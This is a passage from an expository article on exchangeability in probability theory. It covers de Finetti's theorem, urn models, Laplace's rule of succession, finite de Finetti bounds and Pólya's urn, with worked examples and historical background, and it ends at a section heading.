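# Exchangeability: When the Order of Outcomes Can Be Ignored

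## Trials, order and dependence

A series of trials, such as coin tosses, is exchangeable for a person who considers every ordering of the same results equally probable. For that person, seven heads followed by three tails is as probable as three tails followed by seven heads, or any other single arrangement of those ten results, so the count of heads is as useful for prediction as the full record. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the central theorem on the subject in 1929. Statisticians constantly rely on exchangeability, but they usually start from a formula that already includes the assumption, and O'Neill (2009) remarks in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect* that many of them are unaware of the property.

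Exchangeability suits some cases much better than others. *Exchangeable beliefs*, a textbook chapter, contrasts a thousand rocks from one crater on Mars, each of which may contain the mineral haematite, with the price of a stock on a thousand consecutive days, each of which may bring a fall. Suppose someone must guess the result for item 735 after choosing a hundred others to look at. Most people would want to see the days around day 735 for the stock, but any unsystematic hundred of the rocks would do, and nobody would mind much if the catalogue of rocks had been shuffled.

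### Joint and conditional probability

The joint probability of several results is the probability that all of them occur. For two tosses, P(HT) stands for the probability of a head on the first and a tail on the second. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B for someone who has learned A. It equals the joint probability of A and B divided by the probability of A, provided that A is not impossible. Multiplying out gives the product rule:

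P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = P(B) × P(A|B)

Nothing in the rule refers to time. A may come before B or after it, and this will matter below.

Trials are independent if learning the results of some does not change the probabilities of the others. Their joint probabilities are then products of the individual probabilities. For someone certain that a coin is fair, P(HH) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5 after twenty heads in a row. Independent trials that also have the same probabilities are called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. They are always exchangeable, since multiplication gives the same answer in any order, but not all exchangeable trials are i.i.d.

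### A coin of unknown bias

A bag holds two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.3, the other with probability 0.7. Someone picks one of the two with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly without revealing which it is.

The probability of a head on the first toss is the average over the two coins, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The probability of two heads is the average of the squares, 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.21, and so does a tail followed by a head. The probability of two tails is the remaining 0.29.

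P(HT) equals P(TH), as exchangeability requires, and order doesn't affect the probability of longer sequences either. For example, each of the three arrangements of two heads and a tail has probability 0.105. But the tosses are not independent, because P(HH) is 0.29 and independence would make it 0.25. Given a head on the first toss, the probability of a head on the second is 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58.

Updating the probability of each coin gives the same figure. A head is more likely with the 0.7 coin, so after seeing one the observer gives that coin a probability of 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. The probability that the next toss lands heads is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A second head raises this probability to about 0.64, while a tail instead returns it to 0.5. After seven heads and three tails, in any order, it is about 0.69.

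So the observer can learn from the tosses only because they are dependent. Someone who knew that the 0.7 coin was being tossed would give the same probability, 0.7, before the first toss and after the thousandth. O'Neill proves more generally that the trials of an endless exchangeable sequence are independent only for a person who already knows the long-run proportions. How fast anyone else learns depends on how unsure they were at the start. The two-coin observer is very unsure, so the correlation between any two tosses is 0.16. O'Neill's example is a Belgian euro that two statisticians spun 250 times, getting 140 heads. A person who began by expecting a long-run proportion of one half, with a standard deviation of 0.01, should give heads a probability of only about 0.505 on the next spin.

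A finite sequence of trials is exchangeable if reordering the trials never changes their joint probabilities. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) defines an infinite sequence as exchangeable if its first N trials are exchangeable for every N. *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) states the same condition in terms of reorderings that move only finitely many trials.

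If trials are exchangeable, each trial has the same probabilities as every other, and each pair of trials has the same joint probabilities as every other pair. When there are two kinds of result, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many of each kind it contains. A complete set of beliefs about a thousand tosses normally requires about 2^1000 separate probabilities, a number with 302 digits. *Exchangeable beliefs* points out that exchangeability reduces this to a thousand.

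### When each toss starts from the last

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, collected 350,757 coin flips from 48 people to test a physical model of tossing. According to the model, a flipped coin wobbles, spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up, and so lands on that side about 51% of the time. In each run of about a hundred flips, the flippers chose the first starting side at random (or by an algorithm) and started every later flip from the side the coin had just landed on, because this made the results easier to record. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. Heads came up on 50.0% of flips.

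A run of this kind is close to a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next result depend only on the present one. People differed in the strength of their same-side bias, but for a single flipper whose same-side rate is exactly 0.508, the next flip lands heads with probability 0.508 after a head and 0.492 after a tail.

The order of results now matters, though only slightly. The sequence HHT has probability 0.5 × 0.508 × 0.492, or 0.1250. The sequence HTH also has two heads and a tail, but its probability is 0.5 × 0.492 × 0.492, or 0.1210. The flips are therefore not exchangeable, even though each one, taken alone, lands heads with probability one half. Comparing two-flip sequences would not reveal this, because HT and TH are equally probable here too.

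In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995) worked out how such dependence fades. He considers someone drawing balls from a badly shaken urn and putting them back, so that a red ball left near the top makes red slightly more probable on the next draw. Applied to the flipper, his formula gives the probability of heads k flips away from a known head as 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.016^k. This is 0.508 for the neighbouring flip and 0.5001 two flips away, and beyond that the known head makes almost no difference to the probability. For the coin from the bag, by contrast, a head on the first toss raises the probability of a head to 0.58 on both the second toss and the thousandth.

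### Draws from an urn

Jaynes's main example is an urn in which the drawn balls stay out. It holds N balls, of which M are red and the rest white. Someone draws them blindfold, one at a time, and lays each aside. The first ball is red with probability M/N. The second draw looks harder, because the contents of the urn have changed and their new composition depends on what came out. Adding the two cases settles it:

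P(red second) = (M/N) × (M−1)/(N−1) + ((N−M)/N) × M/(N−1) = M/N

When balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, M of them red, each draw is red with probability M/N for anyone who has not seen the other results. Earlier draws change the mix of balls left in the urn, but these changes average out over all the possible earlier results.

The draws are also exchangeable. With three red balls and two white, the sequence red, red, white has probability 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5, and white, red, red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, also 1/5. Reordering the colours changes only the order of the numerators, so the product stays the same.

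It follows that learning the result of a later draw changes the probabilities for an earlier one exactly as much as the reverse, which surprises many people. Let R1 mean red on the first draw and R2 red on the second. By the product rule, P(R1) × P(R2|R1) = P(R2) × P(R1|R2). Both unconditional probabilities are M/N, so they cancel, leaving P(R2|R1) = P(R1|R2). The same holds for any pair of draws, and the common value is (M−1)/(N−1). For example, with one red ball and one white, if the second ball drawn is red, the first must have been white.

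Students still resist this. In *Conditional Probabilities*, a 1986 conference paper, the psychologist Falk describes asking classes about an urn of two white and two black balls. Students easily find that if the first ball drawn is white, the second is white with probability 1/3. When asked for the probability that the first ball was white given that the second is white, some call the question meaningless and most of the others answer 1/2, arguing that "the first ball doesn't care whether the second is white or black". Falk replies that the ball does not care, but we do. In *Assessing Psychology Students' Difficulties with Conditional Probability and Bayesian Reasoning*, Díaz and de la Fuente (2006) gave the same two problems, as multiple-choice questions, to 206 students who had already taken classes on conditional probability. About 60% correctly answered the question about the second ball,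 and 25% the question about the first.

Learning the colour of a later ball changes the observer's information about an earlier one, but it has no effect on the earlier ball itself. At the start, every order in which the balls might leave the urn is equally probable. A report about any draw, early or late, rules out the orders that conflict with it, and this changes the probabilities for every other draw. Jaynes describes it as setting a ball aside, because a red ball that will come out later is unavailable for the earlier draws. Similarly, in two of Falk's examples, a dig changes what archaeologists believe about events thousands of years old, and a symptom changes what a doctor believes about the disease that came before it.

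However, past and future draws can be equally informative without exchangeability. The formula for the same-side flipper depends only on the distance between two flips, so a head is equally strong evidence for another head a given number of flips earlier or later. In an exchangeable sequence, the distance doesn't affect the strength of the evidence either.

### Physical and evidential dependence

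Trials can depend on each other in two ways. Physical dependence means that one trial's result causally changes the conditions of later trials, but never earlier ones, as when someone draws a red ball from the urn and doesn't replace it. Evidential dependence means that one trial's result changes what it is reasonable to expect of another, whether earlier or later, with or without a causal link.

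Outcomes can be evidentially dependent even when none of them affects another. Jaynes imagines a large supply of urns with identical contents and a fresh urn for every draw, so that no draw can affect any other. The draws are independent for someone who knows the contents, and no amount of data should change their probabilities. But if someone knows only that the urns are alike, each draw is evidence about the contents of all of them, and so about every other draw. The coin from the bag is a similar case, since the first toss does not change the coin.

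Events may also depend physically on earlier ones in ways that an observer cannot detect. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic*, argues that one could write a hundred different computer programs in which earlier events completely determine the time of the next, yet whose output has the long-run frequencies of independent events and shows no sign of correlation. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have "almost no chance" of finding it by gathering more data. Jaynes offers no proof, but the random-number generators in ordinary computers are deterministic programs designed to have this property.

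Jaynes uses the urn to argue against the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that probabilities are propensities, or physical tendencies of an experimental set-up. Jaynes argues that the backward probability, that of the first draw given the second, cannot be such a tendency because the second draw has no influence on the first. This seems right, and it counts against treating every conditional probability as a causal influence. But someone who believes in physical chances can accept the product rule and treat the backward probability as an inference from those chances.

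### What remains to settle

Unlike the coin, the urn runs out. If it holds one red ball and one white, the two draws always differ. No third draw could be added while keeping the sequence exchangeable, because every pair among the three would have to differ, which is impossible with two colours. O'Neill shows that two trials in an infinite exchangeable sequence can never be negatively correlated. Under de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has the structure of the coin from the bag, with tosses that are independent given a fixed but unknown probability. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) notes that the result can fail for finite sequences.

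In the bag example, the fixed unknown probability is the bias of an actual coin, either 0.3 or 0.7. For the Martian rocks, or for a single bent coin, the theorem derives an unknown probability only from a symmetry in someone's beliefs, and people disagree about whether that probability describes the world or only that person's beliefs.

It is also not yet clear how to tell when order matters. Draws from the urn influence one another but are exchangeable, so physical influence does not always make order matter. The same-side flipper has equal probabilities at every trial, but the flips are not exchangeable, so equal probabilities do not guarantee that order can be ignored. Sequences whose probabilities change from trial to trial need separate treatment.

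A sequence may also contain dependence that nobody has detected. Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times and John Kerrich tossed one 10,000 times, but neither series could have revealed the same-side bias because, as Bartoš and colleagues point out, the records did not show which side started facing up. A later series of 40,000 tosses included the starting side but was still inconclusive. *Exchangeable beliefs* treats ignoring order as an approximation, acceptable when knowing the order would improve predictions too little to matter. It is harder to say whether a forecaster may assume this about an undetected dependence, because small effects add up over a long sequence. Jaynes considers an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls, where each draw shifts the probability of the next by 0.01, and estimates that the assumption of independence holds reasonably well for fewer than a hundred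 draws.

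## De Finetti's theorem and the fixed unknown probability

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ on every toss, independently of the other tosses. Any sequence with h heads and t tails then has probability θ^h (1−θ)^t, regardless of their order, because each head contributes a factor of θ and each tail a factor of 1−θ.

Someone who doesn't know θ averages θ^h (1−θ)^t over the values of θ, weighting each value by its probability. The observer of the coin from the bag did this with two values. Every term in the average depends only on h and t, so the average does too. A mixture of i.i.d. sequences is therefore always exchangeable.

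The weights make up the mixing distribution, written μ. For the bag, μ has half its weight at 0.3 and half at 0.7. Other mixing distributions spread their weight smoothly over the whole range from 0 to 1, or combine a smooth spread with lumps at particular values. An integral covers all of these cases:

P(a given sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^t dμ(θ)

The integral runs from 0 to 1. It is a weighted average, as before, but it allows for a continuous range of values.

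De Finetti's theorem is the converse. If an infinite sequence of trials with two possible results is exchangeable, then there is exactly one μ for which this equation holds for sequences of results of every length. The theorem does not assume a coin, a bias or independence. Someone who considers order irrelevant, and would still do so however long the trials went on, therefore has the same probabilities for results as someone who believes that one unknown θ applies to every trial.

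### A proof with urns

De Finetti's proof used Fourier analysis. A simpler proof compares the trials with draws from larger and larger urns. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) traces this argument to the Russian mathematician Khinchin, who published it in 1932. The version below follows *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025), which takes it from Heath and Sudderth.

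Take the first n trials, and imagine extending them to some larger number N. Let M be the number of heads in all N trials. Nobody knows M yet, so the probability of a particular result x for the first n trials is an average over its possible values:

P(x) = sum over M of P(M heads in N trials) × P(x | M heads in N trials)

Given M, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the M heads among the N places equally probable. The same is true of an urn with M red balls and N−M white ones that someone empties blindfold. The first n trials therefore have the probabilities of n draws without replacement, and if x contains h heads and t tails,

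P(x | M) = [M(M−1)…(M−h+1)] × [(N−M)(N−M−1)…(N−M−t+1)] / [N(N−1)…(N−n+1)]

Everything so far is exact. Every exchangeable sequence of N trials has the structure of draws from an urn whose composition is uncertain, even if the sequence could not continue beyond N.

If each ball goes back into the urn before the next draw, the draws are like tosses of a coin with θ = M/N. If 6 balls out of 10 are red, the sequence red, red, white has probability 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 0.167 without replacement and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 with replacement. If 600 out of 1,000 are red, the two probabilities are 0.1442 and 0.1440.

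To see why the difference vanishes, suppose the balls are numbered and we draw n times with replacement. If no ball comes up twice, the draws have the same probabilities as draws without replacement. Any two draws pick the same ball with probability 1/N, and there are n(n−1)/2 pairs of draws, so the probability of at least one repeat is at most n(n−1)/(2N). The probabilities of an event under the two methods can't differ by more than this.

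As N grows with n fixed, the probability of x stays the same, because x concerns only the first n trials. If μ_N is the observer's distribution for the proportion of heads in N trials, then for every N the probability of x is within n(n−1)/(2N) of the average of θ^h (1−θ)^t under μ_N. This margin shrinks to zero as N grows.

The last step is to take a limit of the distributions μ_N. They all lie on the interval from 0 to 1, so none of their weight can drift off to infinity. Helly's selection theorem then guarantees that they converge to a limiting distribution μ along some increasing sequence of values of N. Since θ^h (1−θ)^t is continuous in θ, its averages under these distributions converge to its average under μ, so the equation holds for μ.

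Sequences consisting only of heads show that μ is unique. If t is zero, the equation becomes

P(n heads in a row) = ∫ θ^n dμ(θ)

The right-hand side is the nth moment of μ, meaning the average of the nth power of θ. Two different distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 cannot have all the same moments. Anyone who assigns a probability to one head, two heads in a row, three heads in a row and so on therefore determines μ. It also follows that the whole sequence of distributions μ_N converges to μ, because no subsequence can converge to a different limit.

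For the coin from the bag, the probability of one head is 0.5 and the probability of two heads in a row is 0.29. The variance of θ is therefore 0.29 − 0.5² = 0.04, and its standard deviation is 0.2, which is how far each coin's bias lies from 0.5. The probabilities of sequences that include tails follow by subtraction. For example, three heads in a row have probability 0.185, so two heads and then a tail have probability 0.29 − 0.185 = 0.105.

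*An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* starts from the moments and doesn't use the urn. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, gives a short form of the urn proof and shows that the proof doesn't require beliefs about infinite series. It is enough that the observer puts no upper limit on the number of trials, and that learning that number doesn't change the probabilities for the first few.

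### Learning from the results

After seeing h heads and t tails, the observer wants the probability of some further sequence with h′ heads and t′ tails. This is the joint probability of both sequences divided by the probability of the first:

∫ θ^h′ (1−θ)^t′ × θ^h (1−θ)^t dμ(θ) / ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^t dμ(θ)

The expression is again a mixture, but with new weights. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each θ is its old weight times θ^h (1−θ)^t, the probability of the data given θ, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The later trials are still exchangeable once the observer has seen the first ones, so by the uniqueness part of the theorem no other mixing distribution would fit them. An observer who conditions on results directly, without mentioning θ, therefore reaches the same predictions as one who updates μ by Bayes' rule.

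For the coin from the bag, seven heads and three tails multiply the weight of the 0.7 coin by 0.7^7 × 0.3^3 and the weight of the 0.3 coin by 0.3^7 × 0.7^3. The first factor is (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30, times the second, so the probability that it is the 0.7 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.967. This gives the earlier figure of 0.69 for heads on the next toss.

De Finetti described learning in much the same way in his first paper on the subject, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick translated into English (*A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*, 2015). He treated a success and a failure as two operations on the observer's distribution and showed that they commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

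### Why frequencies converge

If θ is known, the strong law of large numbers implies that the proportion of heads converges to θ with probability one. The probability of convergence is still one after averaging over the possible values of θ. Someone with exchangeable beliefs is therefore sure that the proportion will converge, without knowing to what value, and μ is their distribution for the limit. Sequences in which the proportion never converges are conceivable, but together they have probability zero.

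The fixed unknown probability can thus be understood from the results alone, as the long-run frequency of heads. For the coin from the bag, this frequency will be 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability.

It's possible to see frequencies settling down without bringing in θ at all. In any exchangeable sequence, the expected squared difference between the proportion of heads in the first n trials and the proportion in the first N is

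P(HT) × (1/n − 1/N)

For the coin from the bag, P(HT) is 0.21, so the proportion of heads after 100 tosses typically differs by about 0.046 from the proportion after 10,000 tosses, and by only slightly more from the proportion after a million.

Cifarelli and Regazzini explain that de Finetti first proved a law of large numbers for exchangeable events and then derived the theorem from it. His law refers only to finite stretches of trials. For any small margin and any small probability, if n is large enough, the proportion of heads after n trials will lie within the margin of the proportions after each of the next k trials, except with that small probability. The same n works for every k. De Finetti preferred not to assume countable additivity, the usual axiom for adding up infinitely many probabilities. With the axiom, his law implies that a limiting frequency θ exists with probability one,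 but without it only the finite form is available.

As results accumulate, the probability of heads on the next trial also approaches the observed proportion of heads, provided, as de Finetti required, that μ has some weight in every neighbourhood of that proportion. The observer of the bag does not meet this condition. If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses landed heads, this observer would be almost certain of having the 0.7 coin and would give the next head a probability of 0.7. Another thousand tosses with 60% heads would not change that prediction, because the observer had ruled out a long-run frequency of 0.6 from the start. People whose mixing distributions cover the whole range will come to agree with the observed frequency, and so with each other.

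### Laplace's rule of succession

The theorem leaves the choice of μ open. Pierre-Simon Laplace took every value of θ to be equally probable, so that μ spreads its weight uniformly from 0 to 1. The integral for a sequence of m trials with r heads then has a simple value:

∫ θ^r (1−θ)^(m−r) dθ = r! (m−r)! / (m+1)!

There are m!/(r!(m−r)!) such sequences, and multiplying by this number gives 1/(m+1). A uniform μ therefore makes every possible count of heads, from 0 to m, equally probable.

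To find the probability of a head on the next trial, divide the value for r+1 heads in m+1 trials by the value for r heads in m trials:

[(r+1)! (m−r)! / (m+2)!] ÷ [r! (m−r)! / (m+1)!] = (r+1)/(m+2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After seven heads in ten tosses, it gives a probability of 8/12, or 0.667, for heads on the next toss, a little less than the observed proportion of 0.7. The result is the same as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and taking the proportion of heads. The probability is 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after one head, and 3/4 after two heads.

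Applying the rule toss by toss illustrates exchangeability. The sequence HTHH has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. HHHT has different factors but the same probability, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

Laplace's best-known example is the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of recorded history. The sun had risen on all of them, so he put the odds of its rising the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Many later writers made fun of this. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that they tend to leave out Laplace's next sentence, where he adds that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Laplace meant the calculation for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises.

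A more serious problem is that, under a uniform μ, no number of observed sunrises can make it probable that the sun will always rise. If the first n trials were all heads, the probability that the first N will all be heads is (n+1)/(N+1), which approaches zero as N grows. Laplace's five thousand years of sunrises give a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next four thousand years. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this problem in 1918, and at the time it looked like a failure of the whole attempt to base induction on probability.

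But the result comes from the choice of μ. A uniform distribution gives no weight to the single value θ = 1, so an observer who adopts it has ruled out a sequence of nothing but heads from the start. In 1919, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed fixing this by giving the end of the range a positive probability. For example, suppose θ = 1 has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9 is spread uniformly over the range. After 100 heads in a row, the probability that θ = 1 rises to about 0.92.

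De Finetti himself complained that people used Laplace's formula too freely ("and even abused" it), because it is exact only for a uniform μ. In 1937 he gave a rule that holds for any exchangeable sequence. Suppose the first trials produced r heads and s tails. Write ω_r for the probability, judged before any trials, of getting exactly r heads in r+s+1 trials, and ω_(r+1) for the probability of getting r+1. Then

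P(next is heads) = (r+1) ω_(r+1) / [(r+1) ω_(r+1) + (s+1) ω_r]

De Finetti's rule reduces to Laplace's rule if the two counts are equally probable. When μ is smooth and there are many trials, neighbouring counts have nearly equal probabilities, so Laplace's rule is often a fair approximation even for people who don't start from a uniform distribution. De Finetti's rule also covers cases where a success makes another success less likely, such as draws without replacement from an urn of known contents.

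Laplace's rule doesn't depend on an infinite sequence either. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Prevost and L'Huilier considered drawing without replacement from an urn with a known number of balls, where every mixture of white and black was equally probable. They found that after p white balls in m draws, the next is white with probability (p+1)/(m+2), whatever the size of the urn. Broad found the same for draws that are all of one colour. The historian Todhunter thought the agreement with Laplace remarkable. As Zabell explains, the probabilities of the possible counts completely determine exchangeable beliefs about N trials. Laplace's assumptions and those of Prevost and L'Huilier both give each count probability 1/(N+1), so the two sets of beliefs are identical.

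### From Bayes to Hewitt and Savage

Work on the unknown probability began long before work on exchangeability. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, worked out how to reason from observed results to an unknown chance, and his friend Richard Price published the essay in 1764, three years after Bayes died. An entry in Bayes's notebook shows that he had some of the results by 1749. Zabell suspects that he was responding to David Hume, who in his 1748 *Enquiry* had challenged readers to justify reasoning from past to future. Laplace reached the same method independently in 1774. Bayes and Laplace both assumed that the unknown chance existed and treated its possible values as equally probable.

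In 1924 the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson assumed that, for a given number of results of each kind, every order is equally likely. He called this the permutation postulate. Zabell regards it as the decisive step because it replaced the vague question of whether nature resembles an urn with a precise question about a person's judgement. To obtain a rule of succession for trials with more than two kinds of result, Johnson needed a second postulate, that all proportions are equally likely. If there are *a* kinds of result, and one of them has turned up *r* times in *m* trials, the probability that it turns up next is (*r*+1)/(*m*+*a*). He later replaced the second postulate with a weaker one and arrived at (*r*+*k*)/(*m*+*ka*), where *k* may be any positive number. Johnson did not find de Finetti's theorem because he worked only with finite numbers of trials.

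In 1924, Jules Haag described exchangeable events at a mathematical congress in Toronto and offered an incomplete proof of the theorem. De Finetti, who did not know of Haag's work, presented a full proof at the next congress, in Bologna in September 1928, when he was 22 and working at the statistical institute in Rome. He called a repeatable event a "random phenomenon" if all sequences with the same number of successes were equally probable. He counted coins, dice and roulette wheels as random phenomena. He excluded a marksman's shots, because practice and fatigue bunch the hits together, as well as rainy days, which come in spells, and the days on which a neighbour shaves, which are too evenly spaced.

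A longer version followed in 1930 and a philosophical paper in 1931. Three notes in 1933 extended the theorem from yes-or-no events to numerical quantities. His best-known account, a long French paper, appeared in 1937. Writers therefore disagree about the theorem's date. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) cites the Bologna paper as 1929, and Zabell prefers 1931. The French paper appeared in English in 1964 and the 1931 paper in 1993, judging by the references in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021). De Finetti used the word "equivalent". In the 1930s he credited the name "exchangeable" to the mathematician Pólya, but in 1976 he credited it to Fréchet.

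In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved the theorem for a very wide class of possible results. When there are more than two possible results, a probability distribution replaces the single number θ. For a die, this consists of six probabilities that add up to one; for measurements of length, it may be any probability curve. The trials are independent given the distribution, and μ describes uncertainty about which distribution it is.

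Hewitt and Savage argued geometrically. If two people have exchangeable beliefs, any average of their beliefs is exchangeable too, so the exchangeable beliefs form a shape without dents, like a solid triangle. The i.i.d. sequences are its corners, the points that are not averages of other points. Every point in such a shape is an average of corners, so every exchangeable belief is a mixture of i.i.d. ones. The theorem does need some restriction on the possible results. In 1979, Dubins and Freedman constructed an example for which its usual form is false.

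### Finite sequences

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. The simplest example is the urn with one red ball and one white, whose two draws always differ. If a mixture of coins had the same probabilities, the average of θ would have to be 1/2. The probability of two reds would be the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average of θ because the difference between them is the variance of θ. The mixture would therefore give two reds a probability of at least 1/4, but the urn gives zero.

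For two trials this is the only obstacle, because a mixture exists whenever P(RR) is at least the square of P(R). For an urn that is half red, the probability that the first two balls are both red gets closer to the required 1/4 as the urn gets bigger, but reaches it only in the limit. It is 0 with two balls, 1/6 with four, 2/9 with ten and 0.247 with a hundred. Persi Diaconis, who used the two-ball example in 1977, also showed that if a run of trials can be extended to a longer exchangeable sequence, the exceptions to the theorem occupy a smaller region the longer the extension. De Finetti had asked in 1969 how far a given sequence can be extended.

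Learning a total has an effect similar to that of a finite urn. In an example from Polson and Zantedeschi, a coin lands heads with a known probability of 0.2, but about 80% of a particular run of N tosses must be heads. Each toss in the run then has a probability of heads close to 0.8. The tosses are exchangeable, and if N is large, any few of them are nearly independent. But the constraint applies to those N tosses, and the probabilities it gives are generally inconsistent with those for a run of N+1 tosses under the same constraint. The two sets of probabilities therefore do not describe the beginning of one infinite sequence.

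In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error from treating k trials of an exchangeable run of n as if the theorem applied. If each trial has c possible results, the distance between the true probabilities of the k trials and the closest mixture of i.i.d. sequences is at most 2ck/n. They define this distance as twice the largest difference in the probability of any event, so for coin tosses, where c = 2, no event's probability is wrong by more than 2k/n. The error is at most 0.02 for ten tosses from an exchangeable run of a thousand, and at most 0.002 for a yes-or-no poll of 1,000 people out of a million.

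The proof extends the urn argument. Given the number of heads in all n trials, the k trials are draws without replacement, while the mixture treats them as draws with replacement. Diaconis and Freedman bounded the difference for a single urn and then averaged over the possible urns. The mixing distribution in the bound is the distribution of the proportion of heads in all n trials.

A second bound in the same paper, k(k−1)/n, applies to any number of kinds of result. Half of this bound is the maximum error for a single event. For coins, the second bound is tighter than the first only when k is less than five, but when every result may be different, it is close to the best possible. The birthday problem provides an example. Suppose 23 balls are drawn without replacement from 365 balls of different colours. No colour can repeat, but in any mixture of i.i.d. sequences on these colours, the probability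 of at least one repeat is 0.507 or more. Every mixture therefore gets the probability of a repeat wrong by at least 0.507, compared with the halved bound of 0.693.

Neither rate can be improved, and *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) still describes both as tight. For urns with equal numbers of two colours, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* notes that the error is roughly proportional to the fraction of the urn drawn. A sample can therefore be safely treated as i.i.d. given θ only if it is a small fraction of the urn.

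Recent work has sharpened the constants and measured the error differently. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, use relative entropy. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the probability that the correct distribution gave to what happened, subtract the logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to it, and average the difference under the correct distribution. They show that it is at most

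(c−1) k(k−1) / [2(n−1)(n−k+1)]

For ten tosses out of a thousand, this is about 0.000045. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit of 0.005 on the error for any single event, a quarter of the 1980 bound. For the poll, the limit falls from 0.002 to 0.0005.

The same three mathematicians extended the approach to outcomes of any kind in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024). Their best bound is the negative logarithm of the probability that k draws with replacement from n different balls include no repeats. It is about 0.71 for 23 draws from 365 balls, and an urn in which every ball has a different colour reaches it exactly. They also note, as Diaconis and Freedman had, that the bounds for finite sequences hold for outcomes of any kind, while the infinite theorem, which looks weaker, needs some restriction on them.

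Johnson and colleagues leave open whether the error always shrinks as the run gets longer. The bounds on the error shrink, but each additional trial also changes the mixing distribution, and nobody has ruled out that for some sequences the fit to the first k trials gets slightly worse before it gets better.

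## Probabilities that change from trial to trial

By De Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence can be treated as tosses of a single coin whose bias never changes. But outcomes can also be exchangeable when conditions change between trials. Draws without replacement, for example, alter the urn every time and are still exchangeable. Whether order matters must therefore depend on the kind of change.

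A test that works one trial at a time makes such cases easier to sort. Fortini and Petrone, in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, present one for endless sequences. A sequence is exchangeable exactly when two conditions hold after any number of trials:

- **Counts condition:** the probabilities for the next result depend only on how many results of each kind have occurred, and not on their order.
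- **Swap condition:** whatever came before, the next two results are as probable in one order as in the other.

Under the swap condition, two neighbouring results can change places, and under the counts condition, this doesn't change the predictions for later trials. Repeated swaps of neighbours can turn any ordering into any other.

### Pólya's urn

An urn holds one red ball and one white. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Eggenberger and Pólya described this urn in 1923. According to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007), Pólya intended it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

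The composition changes at every draw, and each colour becomes more probable after it comes up. Yet the three ways of drawing two reds and a white have the same probability:

P(RRW) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

P(RWR) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

P(WRR) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

Each denominator is the number of balls in the urn, which grows by one with each draw whatever the colour. The first red ball drawn has numerator 1 and the second has numerator 2, no matter when they are drawn, and the same is true for white. Any sequence of m draws with r reds therefore has probability r! (m−r)! / (m+1)!.

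This is also the value of Laplace's integral for a coin whose unknown bias has a uniform distribution. Each sequence of results has the same probability for the urn as for the coin. Laplace's rule of succession, (r+1)/(m+2), is the proportion of red balls in the urn after m draws. The imaginary head and tail in that rule correspond to the two balls in the urn at the start.

An urn that starts with *a* red balls and *b* white ones matches a different mixing distribution, the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). More balls at the start mean slower learning. For example, the confident belief that the Belgian euro was nearly fair matches an urn with about 1,250 balls of each colour, so adding 250 balls barely shifts the proportion of red.

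As the draws go on, the proportion of red balls settles to a value that differs from run to run. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Pemantle finds that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of this, and that economists have rediscovered it under the name "lock-in".

Someone watching the urn might attribute the long-run proportion to luck in the first few draws, while someone tossing the coin would attribute it to a bias fixed before the first toss. Both accounts give every record of results the same probability, so no record, however long, can be evidence for one over the other. Finding out whether the draws physically affect one another would require looking inside the urn or interfering with it. Fortini and Petrone note that Bayesian statisticians use Pólya's urn without supposing that anything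 evolves physically. For them, the added balls represent accumulating information.

### Small changes to the urn

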